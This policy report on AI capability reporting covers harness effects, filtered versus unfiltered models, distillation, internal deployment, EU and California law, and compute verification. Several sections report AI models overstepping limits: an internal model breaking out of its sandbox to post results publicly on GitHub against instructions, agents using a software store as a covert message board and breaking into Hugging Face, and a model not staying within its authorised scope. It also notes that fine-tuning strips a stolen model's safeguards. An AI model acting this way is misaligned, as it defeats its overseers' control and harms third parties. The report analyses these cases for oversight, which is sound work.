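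Repeated attempts help in a predictable way if they are independent. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Astra attempted two of the extra problems three times each and solved each one once. If its true chance of solving a problem was one in three, five attempts would give it an 87% chance of at least one success. But three attempts are far too few to estimate that chance well, and more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success. Epoch tried most of the other 63 problems two to five times without a solution. Repeated attempts also work best where a computer can check for success, as it can with a Lean proof or an attack that opens a file. If a model drafts twenty legal opinions, a lawyer has to read them to find the good one.

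Rules on training runs and clusters wouldn't cover this kind of effort. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, $220,000 buys 22 billion tokens. Generating them with a model of D's size would take 4.4×10²² FLOP, about 0.02% of D's training compute. D's cluster could do it in 73 minutes at a tenth of its peak speed. In Ansari's more dramatic example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. This is a possibility that hasn't been measured, but it would mean that any threshold between the two misses a model as capable as one it covers.

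The answer format a test requires can also lower a score. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a solution but run out of money while formalising it. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Comparing that release with Astra's two solutions would require knowing how much OpenAI spent on each problem, including those it failed to solve.

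### The public version and the one behind it

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its system card for two products with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and blocks certain requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations.

One of Anthropic's tests starts with 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model has to turn a crash into a program that can read a secret file, and gets five trials on each group. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, and Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, in 131. (These results don't show that either model could break into an ordinary user's browser, because the test leaves out several of Firefox's defences.)

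Anthropic reports no such result for Fable 5.1. Its filters caught all the cyber tests and, on most interfaces, passed the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An official who tested the public service would mostly have measured Opus 4.8 and learned little about what a thief could do with Fable 5.1's weights.

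The filters are separate from the model. One component checks the model's internal activity for signs of a cyber request, and a second model examines the conversations it flags. A thief who took only the main model's weights would not have to run either. The stolen model would still refuse some requests, but the thief could train it not to.

Even the name "Mythos 5.1" doesn't identify a single version. Anthropic describes it in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. Anthropic ran the cyber tests with safeguards off, while vetted life scientists get a version with relaxed rules for biology. Large customers also use the model indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws. An authority that received only a list of product names might not realise that all of these use the same weights.

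A report about the unfiltered model alone would overstate what the public can do. Officials need the unfiltered result to judge the risk from theft and the filtered result to judge the risk of misuse by ordinary customers. The filtered result can change without any new training. Anthropic chose to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, and it could presumably change that by adjusting the filters. A developer should have to report when it loosens a safeguard, even if the model stays the same. The June 2026 order covered both versions of the earlier model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which suggests that officials didn't trust the filters that separated them.

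### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can also transfer a model's abilities from one set of weights, the "teacher", to another, the "student". The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the term originally referred only to training the student on the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "Paris" 96% and "Lyon" 2%, the student learns both figures. Hosted services don't provide the full set of probabilities, so customers can train a student only on the text they receive.

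The text is still useful, especially if it shows the steps towards an answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model with three billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models. The small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training it on questions and final answers alone raised the score to only 3.43%. On the harder MATH problems, worked solutions raised its score to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11.25% for questions and final answers alone. The very low starting score on GSM8K suggests that the model often failed to give answers in the expected format before this training, so part of its gain there may have come from learning the format.

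American developers say that Chinese rivals have done this on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A later Anthropic report, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July. According to the website Just Security, OpenAI had also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models.

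The American government's claims go further than the companies' figures. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategy. China has rejected such claims. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

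The developers making these claims have a commercial interest in making them. They compete with cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the developers have invested enormous sums and don't want a rival to give the results away. It also cites a claim that the American start-up Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, among others, to generate early training data. None of this shows that Anthropic's counts are wrong, but only Anthropic has the records they are based on.

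### How much passes to the student

A count of exchanges measures how much text a company collected, but that is only loosely related to how much its model improved. Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that the other two companies had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He still didn't think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make a model trained on them worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem.

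Lambert wrote before the larger figures came out. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as he assumed for the earlier ones, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the earlier exchanges. That would weaken his argument about quantity, but not his point about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and learning from the results. The student model has to make these attempts itself, so a company still needs its own chips and training methods for this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the major improvements to reinforcement learning.

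Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) gives the most useful independent estimate. Epoch thinks distillation might let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 model to teach smaller models. The scores below are for AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), the MATH problems, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

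| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. An authority that tested only MATH would have concluded that the transfer was nearly complete. Epoch also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would make them look better than they are in general use.

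The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* makes the stronger claim that distillation is essential to the rise of Chinese models. It bases this on Chinese research papers, which can show that people are working on the technique but not how good their companies' models would be without it. Measuring that would require training two large models with the same compute, only one of them on a rival's answers, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

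Better methods make up for part of company E's fortyfold shortfall in compute, but for E to match D, distillation would have to make up for the remaining factor of 5 to 11. As a rough check, Epoch's estimate makes a factor of 5 plausible, but probably not 11, and some of the progress in methods may itself have come from distillation. E's model is therefore more likely to match D's in a few areas, such as coding, than in all areas.

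### Why a transfer of weights still matters

Defenders of weight-based reporting can accept most of this and still want a record when a weights file moves. A student model can learn only from the answers it gets. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it routed certain questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A rival collecting answers to those questions would have been learning from Opus 4.8, while a rival with the weights would have had Fable 5's abilities in those subjects without training anything.

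The recipient would also be unsupervised. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run, and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. But these methods depend on a cooperative operator, and none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, though some controls outside it can survive.

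Harness effects do little to weaken this argument. Someone who receives only the weights has to build a harness, but a harness is ordinary software and costs far less than a large training run. Anyone running the model on their own machines could also see the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers, and could carry it over between steps as OpenAI does.

But a student is also a weights file. E can run its model without supervision, and so can anyone who downloads it. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. That is probably true, although the students may also lack the abilities that the safeguards were hiding. The further the student falls short of the teacher, the more the original weights would add. For a narrow skill with plenty of training examples, the difference might be small.

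A government should therefore require a report when weights are transferred, because a transfer can't be undone and gives the recipient the whole model at once. But it shouldn't assume that only the listed recipients have similar abilities.

### What to put beside the model's name

Suppose D has to report results on the private set of 100 hacking tasks described earlier. A useful entry might look like this (the figures are invented).

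| Item | D's entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Same file as the public API and the copy on D's foreign cloud |
| Safeguards | Off for this test; with them on, the model refuses 94 of the 100 tasks |
| Harness | Keeps its reasoning between steps and can delegate to ten copies of itself |
| Tools | Command line and code editor, with no internet access |
| Running budget | Up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt, three attempts per task |
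| Result | 31 tasks completed on the first attempt, 44 within three |

The entry also shows a flaw in the earlier trigger, which required a report once a model completed 50 tasks. D's model might complete 50 with five attempts per task, so D could avoid the trigger by allowing only three. When the authority writes the threshold, it has to specify the budget, the harness, the tools and whether the safeguards should be on or off.

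A fixed harness makes models comparable but can badly understate the ability of a model designed to work differently, as Astra's standard score did. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result and label them clearly. An authority could likewise require one test under its own conditions and another under the best conditions the developer has found. The developer could describe its harness by function, as in the table, without handing over the code.

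The second result would go out of date whenever somebody found a better harness. D should have to update the result if a new harness raised the score by, say, ten points, but D can report only the harnesses it knows about. Its customers may build better ones, and D might not hear of them until a customer publishes the results.

E's form would also need to list the other models whose outputs E's model was trained on. Officials would learn more about E's model from this list than from its compute total. E might leave out D's name if collecting the outputs broke D's terms of use, and D's customer records would then be the best way to check.

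## Models in use before or without release

D could have filled in that form five months before it had a customer, but only a rule that applied to the training run, the cluster or the developer could have required it to. This matters more the further internal models are ahead of the models officials can buy and test.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months, so a government that could test only open-weight models would be roughly six months behind the developers' own engineers. The lead in a single skill can be much larger than the average. Developers also use internal models to help build their next ones, which makes an early report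 more valuable.

### Three models OpenAI kept to itself

Mathematics provides the most public evidence of models being used before or without release. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems that had been open for at least a decade. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

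Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but didn't say how many others it had spent that much on without solving them. The same question applies to the 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. But many do have one, so the manuscripts are good evidence that the model can do research-level mathematics at least some of the time. Governments learned this only because OpenAI chose to publish. A developer whose internal model was equally good at finding software flaws would have less reason to disclose this.

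OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI reportedly kept it as a base for further training, so its abilities could still be passed on to a successor. Under a rule triggered by release, OpenAI would never have to report GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI later sold a model built on it in the EU, the Commission's method of counting compute would probably include the compute used for GPT-6.1, so officials might infer from the total that a predecessor existed.

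In the third case, OpenAI gave some staff access to the model behind the May disproof, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an evaluation in which the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the rules of the public benchmark required.

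OpenAI paused access after incidents like this, wrote new tests based on them, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking each action separately. It did not say when the pause began, but it had restored limited access several weeks before it published the post. Its existing tests had missed these behaviours, so a report based on those tests would have left them out. Officials would have needed a second report after staff had used the model for a while.

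### The July intrusion

On 21 July, the day after that post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes the company as naming GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model".

OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that the second model was an internal research model that it had never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. OpenAI had earlier called it "pre-release", which suggested that the model was on its way to customers. This model carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, running without the filters that customers get. Sol was apparently already on sale, since OpenAI had described only the other model as pre-release.

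KQED also mentions a Bloomberg report that three models took part. The third may be another internal model from the same family as Astra. That model attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but OpenAI says the attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

The research model was about the same scale as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents. If "scale" here means training compute, officials who saw only a compute figure would have had little warning of the difference.

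The table shows who learned what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking evaluation were using an internal software store as a message board and a route through the network |
| 6 July | JFrog, which makes the software store | Its product had a flaw that agents had exploited |
| 16 July | The public, from Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems |
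| 20 July | Hugging Face, from OpenAI | The attackers were probably OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | The public, from OpenAI | OpenAI's models were involved |
| 26 August | The public, from OpenAI | The research model was the main attacker, and OpenAI had never meant to release it |

KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but doesn't say when. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July, so Hugging Face waited nine days to find out who was responsible. The two companies made the connection partly by comparing stolen credentials.

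The warning on 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A duty to report the alert would have given officials two weeks to act, but might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet understand why the message board mattered, and a short notice from them would probably have made it sound like a minor technical problem.

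### From first use to release

Developers rarely publish the date their staff started using a model. Pistillo quotes documents on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that mention internal use before release, but the quoted passages don't include a start date. The table lists three models for which the start and end of internal use before release are both at least roughly documented.

| Model | Earliest documented internal use | Release | Time between |
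|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | Six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks before the announcement | Announced in spring 2026 | At least six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 or earlier | From 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |

The GPT-4 interval comes from OpenAI's system card, which Pistillo cites, and the starting month is calculated from it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the figure for Mythos Preview in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The first date for Astra is the date of Willison's note, which quotes OpenAI on "an internal version of Astra".

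These dates show that models can spend weeks or months in use before release, but not whether the wait is getting shorter. Two of the three intervals are minimums, and Astra must have been running for some time before 1 August to produce the ten solutions that OpenAI announced. The end of Astra's interval is also uncertain, because OpenAI began the release with selected organisations on 3 September, while Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), dated 8 September, describes Astra as released "this week".

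It is also hard to tell whether two versions are the same model. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 late in training, and more people used them over time, so there was no single first day of use. The model that attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July belonged to Astra's family but had different post-training. Counting it as Astra would add 13 days to the interval.

A table like this also omits every model that never reaches customers. Neither the research model in the July intrusion nor GPT-6.1 Astra has a release date, for example. An average based on released models therefore leaves out the ones that could stay internal longest.

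### What California asks about internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, which the EU's AI Act doesn't. The safety framework that a large frontier developer has to publish must cover how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. According to the codified text at Counsel Stack, the law provides a confidential channel for these summaries and requires the state's incident form to record whether an incident involved internal use.

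This is the closest thing in American law to a regular report on unreleased models, but it covers risk rather than capability. If D concluded that its internal model posed little risk of catastrophe, it could report that conclusion in a summary without giving the model's test scores, the date staff began using it, or the number of agents running. The duty applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover a strong internal model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

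Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty like this revives the incentive not to look for dangers, unless the law sets a minimum standard for assessments. They also object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. As a result, the federal government might never see the summary, even though it would usually have to deal with a threat to national security.

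The July intrusion didn't trigger the separate duty to report incidents. According to Mission Local, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and that the requirement of a materially greater catastrophic risk is the bigger obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state for a stricter law.

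### The European dispute

A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, so the European dispute matters most for models a developer keeps for itself. The AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A system is a model together with the software that lets people use it. For general-purpose models, however, the Act mentions only placing on the market, and it isn't clear that a model used only by the developer's staff has been placed on any market.

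Two other passages support this narrow reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, says the duties apply once a model is on the market.

Pistillo bases his main argument for the opposite reading on the same recital. Under that recital, when a company integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. Engineers seldom work with a bare model, because a model needs tools and permissions to edit code or run an experiment, and these make it part of a system. On this reading, a developer that gave its engineers in Paris an internal coding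 agent would place the underlying model on the market that day.

He adds that under the narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weak, specialised internal tools but not its most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines also support his reading, since their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes.

An exemption in Recital 97 also makes his case harder. The model duties don't apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that writes much of the code for the next commercial model looks essential to that product, while one that only drafts the staff newsletter does not. Most internal use probably falls somewhere between these examples, and developers would argue about whether the exemption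 covers it.

The Act separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale work under controlled conditions as scientific research, but work to improve a product or scale up its production as product development. Applied to AI, the test would exempt a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not one that speeds up the training of the next commercial model. The test is sensible, although courts are not obliged to accept it.

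Ansari writes that Pistillo "establishes" that the Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but Pistillo calls the question open. Even on his reading, the research model in the July intrusion would be hard to classify. A few staff used it for research, and it may never have been used in the Union. OpenAI was also testing it at the time, and the Act excludes testing before a model is put into service.

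Officials may still learn about internal use from reports on models that reach the market. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models. They also agree to describe the techniques they intend to use to develop it further over the next six months, including any help from other AI systems. Officials could therefore learn from D's report on its API model how D had used it in the five months before launch, but too late to act on most of that information.

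### Which internal models to report

Developers can object that they train many research models and discard most of them within days or weeks. A register with an entry for each would be large, always out of date, and mostly about models that nobody will use again. OpenAI had trouble listing even the relatives of one dangerous model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found another checkpoint still in use. This supports the objection to an exact register, but it also suggests that developers should keep a better list for their own purposes, because they can't shut down a model they don't know is running.

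The authority could ask for much less than the full list, for instance one entry for each family of models that a developer has used internally for more than 30 days or that more than 100 employees have used. Counting by family would stop a developer from restarting the 30-day count every time it saves a new snapshot. Under this rule, D would have had to report its model one month into internal use, four months before the first sale.

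The July case shows that these two tests would not be enough. Only a few employees used the research model. Its first documented use in the incident was on 26 June, and OpenAI stopped all training and inference with it 29 days later, on 25 July. Unless OpenAI had been using the model or related models earlier, the first report would have been due just after the shutdown.

Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, far more than the number of staff. A breadth test should therefore count automated use as well as employees, for example by measuring tokens. If each of the 1,200 agents had written 50 tokens per second continuously for five days, they would have produced about 26 billion tokens in total. Their actual output was probably lower, so a threshold of a trillion tokens would have missed them by a wide margin, while a threshold of ten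 billion might have caught them. The lower threshold would also cover a lot of ordinary research, which is acceptable only if the first notice is very short.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection, as the long-horizon model's upload to GitHub shows. The upload contained a new method for adjusting a small model's learning rate during training. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but others had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. When another company evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, the model also used the method. A rival that reads a description of a training method can copy it within days, so an authority shouldn't collect such descriptions without a specific need.

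It can learn about capability without them. A developer could report a test entry like D's for its strongest internal model, and state what staff and agents were using it for. The existence of an unreleased model is less sensitive, since OpenAI has often announced one when presenting a mathematical result. Confidentiality would have to protect exceptions, such as a start-up that doesn't want rivals to know it has caught up.

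A register of unreleased models would tempt spies as much as the filings proposed in the United States in 2024. They could learn from it which company had the best model for hacking, perhaps months before anyone could buy it. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymise and combine reports. That would help, but there are so few leading developers that spies might still guess which one a report described. Leaving security details at the company's offices, as the American proposal would have allowed, would help more. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share reports with the federal government and allies, but each agency that receives a copy is another place it could be stolen from.

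Arnold and Llerena note that a reporting deadline just before launch encourages a company to hurry its assessments. Reporting at regular intervals would at least avoid that problem. A developer that had to report every three months on its strongest internal model would have the same duty whether it released the model, shelved it or never meant to sell it, and could not avoid reporting by calling the model a research prototype.

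## Whether the reports can be checked

A developer that must report on its strongest internal model every three months could report on its second strongest instead. To detect this, an authority needs records kept by someone other than the developer, such as a bank, a chip supplier, an electricity company or a customer. Depending on what the rule covers, there may be many such records or almost none.

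In his April 2026 survey of hardware-level controls, Ansari finds that the EU's Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all depend on compute figures that developers calculate themselves. None of the three governments has an independent technical way to check them.

### The paper trail of a weights file

Chinese exporters decide for themselves whether the interim registration covers their technology, according to ITHome's reprint of the ministry's answers, and customs officers never see the file. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that when there is no contract, exporters must even judge whether an action is reportable.

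Self-classification didn't work very well under the existing catalogue. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a guide by lawyers who advise Chinese technology companies, says the entry on personalised recommendations could cover algorithms that a great many internet companies use, but few had declared theirs and had the case accepted for review. The lawyers blame vague technical parameters, an opaque approval process and companies' poor understanding of the rules, among other things. Companies more often registered contracts for technology that anyone may export freely, mainly because this helped them move money within a multinational group and satisfy the tax authorities.

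Companies evidently register when they need the certificate for something else, and a government can use this to enforce reporting. The Chinese ministry requires exporters of solar technology to present their licence when they deal with banks, tax offices and customs. A bank that won't process a payment without the certificate probably catches more unreported exports than an inspector who visits once a year. Officials could also compare the expected value on each AI registration with the money received.

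Bank records don't help when nobody pays, as when a developer releases weights openly or developer D copies its weights to its own foreign cloud. If a separate subsidiary ran that cloud, there would probably be a contract, because tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other for technology. The Mondaq guide reports that many Chinese groups already register such internal contracts.

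Changes of ownership leave better evidence than file transfers, since company registers and share-purchase agreements record them. It has been less clear whether they count as technology exports. Before Announcement No. 48, some local commerce offices told lawyers that a change in shareholding could be a technology export. Others thought it usually wasn't, unless an investor contributed the technology as capital or the technology got a new owner. The registration now covers changes of "actual control", which National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists among its open questions.

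An auditor inside the company could learn much more. Cloud invoices show whether it rents chips abroad, access logs show who copied a large file, and contracts with foreign customers often specify where the provider will process their data. The auditor can also count the parameters in the weights file, so China's two-trillion-parameter test is much easier to verify than its compute test. A developer could file a hash, a short code computed from the weights, with its report. Officials who later found an identical copy could then identify the registered model, though the hash wouldn't match a version that somebody had trained further.

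To audit a foreign recipient, officials would need its consent or help from its own government.

### Finding the chips

Purchase records are the best evidence of who has AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for the largest sites and had to rely on public sources. A government that can demand invoices and building permits should do better.

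Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other chips to China and 3.36 million to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as D has, although there is no evidence that they are all in one place.

Satellite images help locate large sites. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. This was a single study, and it was based on public information, so intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

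An electricity company can tell that a customer uses 10 megawatts day and night, but not why. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Officials who relied on electricity records alone would count far too many AI clusters. Chip sales records would remove most of these mistakes, because smelters and paper mills don't buy thousands of Nvidia chips.

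Spreading training over many sites weakens rules that rely on large clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends requiring registration based on computing throughput or memory.

### From chips to operations

None of this evidence gives the number of operations in a training run. Suppose inspectors have counted D's 100,000 H100s and know that the run took 58 days. To estimate the total, they still have to guess the utilisation. Over the usual range of 20% to 60%, the estimate runs from 10²⁶ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and the upper figure doubles if D trained in 8-bit arithmetic.

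The estimate still helps inspectors catch an implausible report. If D declared 3×10²⁵ FLOP, its chips would have run at 6% of their peak speed, and inspectors would want to know why. They couldn't tell 1.5×10²⁶ from 2×10²⁶, but either figure would put D above the American and Chinese thresholds.

The invoice from E's data centre shows about 3.5 million chip-hours. At 60% utilisation, that is 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP if E trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the EU's threshold, or 1.5×10²⁵ if it trained in 8-bit, which is above it. So the Commission couldn't determine from the invoice whether E should have notified it.

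It would have to ask E for its training records, so that an auditor could work out the total from 6*ND* and compare it with the estimate from the hardware. If the two roughly agree, the declared figure is probably right. But E both keeps the records and makes the declaration, so this comparison is better at catching errors than deliberate fraud.

The inspectors in D's case also needed to know that the chips spent those 58 days on one training run. Chips also use electricity when they run a model for customers, and a cluster can do both training and customer work in the same week.

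### Which verification methods exist

Ansari rates twenty hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The table covers those that could help check a report. It leaves out most of the mechanisms for restricting or disabling chips, which go beyond reporting.

| Method | What it could confirm | Ansari's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types and networking at one provider | Usable now |
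| Power monitoring | A large, steady electrical load | Usable now, but needs other evidence to identify AI |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now where operators cooperate |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on the site | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Chip registry | Where each chip went after manufacture | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
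| Secure area on the chip | Which program ran, and with what result | Needs research for large training runs |
| Proof of training | That a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
| Operation counter on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Needs research |
| Separate "guarantee processor" | Operations performed, data used, and work that did not take place | Needs research |

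Operators can classify workloads using signals such as power consumption and network traffic, without reading the customer's code. In tests on ten types of model, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. That could still produce many false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier was wrong about 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, it would flag 19 training jobs and 49 others. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers trying to mislead them.

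Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres, which rules out China but not Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system and would cost less than $1 million over several years. This would suit Malaysia's aim of keeping restricted chips in the country, because it confirms where a chip is without revealing what it computes.

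Proof of training comes closest to checking the declared run itself. The developer saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals, together with a record of the data it used in between. A verifier picks one interval, starts from the earlier snapshot, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later snapshot. Repeating 1% of D's run would take D's whole cluster about 14 hours. The verifier would also need to see D's data and weights, so one proposal is to do the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run D declared, so it couldn't show that D had no others.

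The guarantee processor is meant to deal with that problem. It would sit in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the rest of the computer and account for everything the chip did, so that a developer could also prove it had not done a certain kind of work. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect to compromise on security in early versions.

Parts of the other two research methods already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against tampering. The H100 also has a secure area that can produce a signed statement about the program it ran. According to Ansari, current versions don't work across many chips at once, which a large training run would require.

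Ansari cites an estimate that building secure counters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If manufacturers started now, a regulator could rely on the counters between 2032 and 2034. A reporting rule written before then has to depend on inspections, sales records and audits. Seven of the eight sets of treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

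The hardware wouldn't need to withstand every attack to be useful. Ansari recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires that interference leave traces an inspector can find later. The risk of leaving such traces would probably deter most companies.

### What a seller knows about its customer

A seller of hosted services can find out who opened an account, who pays for it and, with more effort, who owns the customer's company. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the American rule on rented chips, warns that a customer's registered address, the company that signs the contract and the company that benefits may all differ. The seller therefore has to trace the whole chain of shareholders and controllers.

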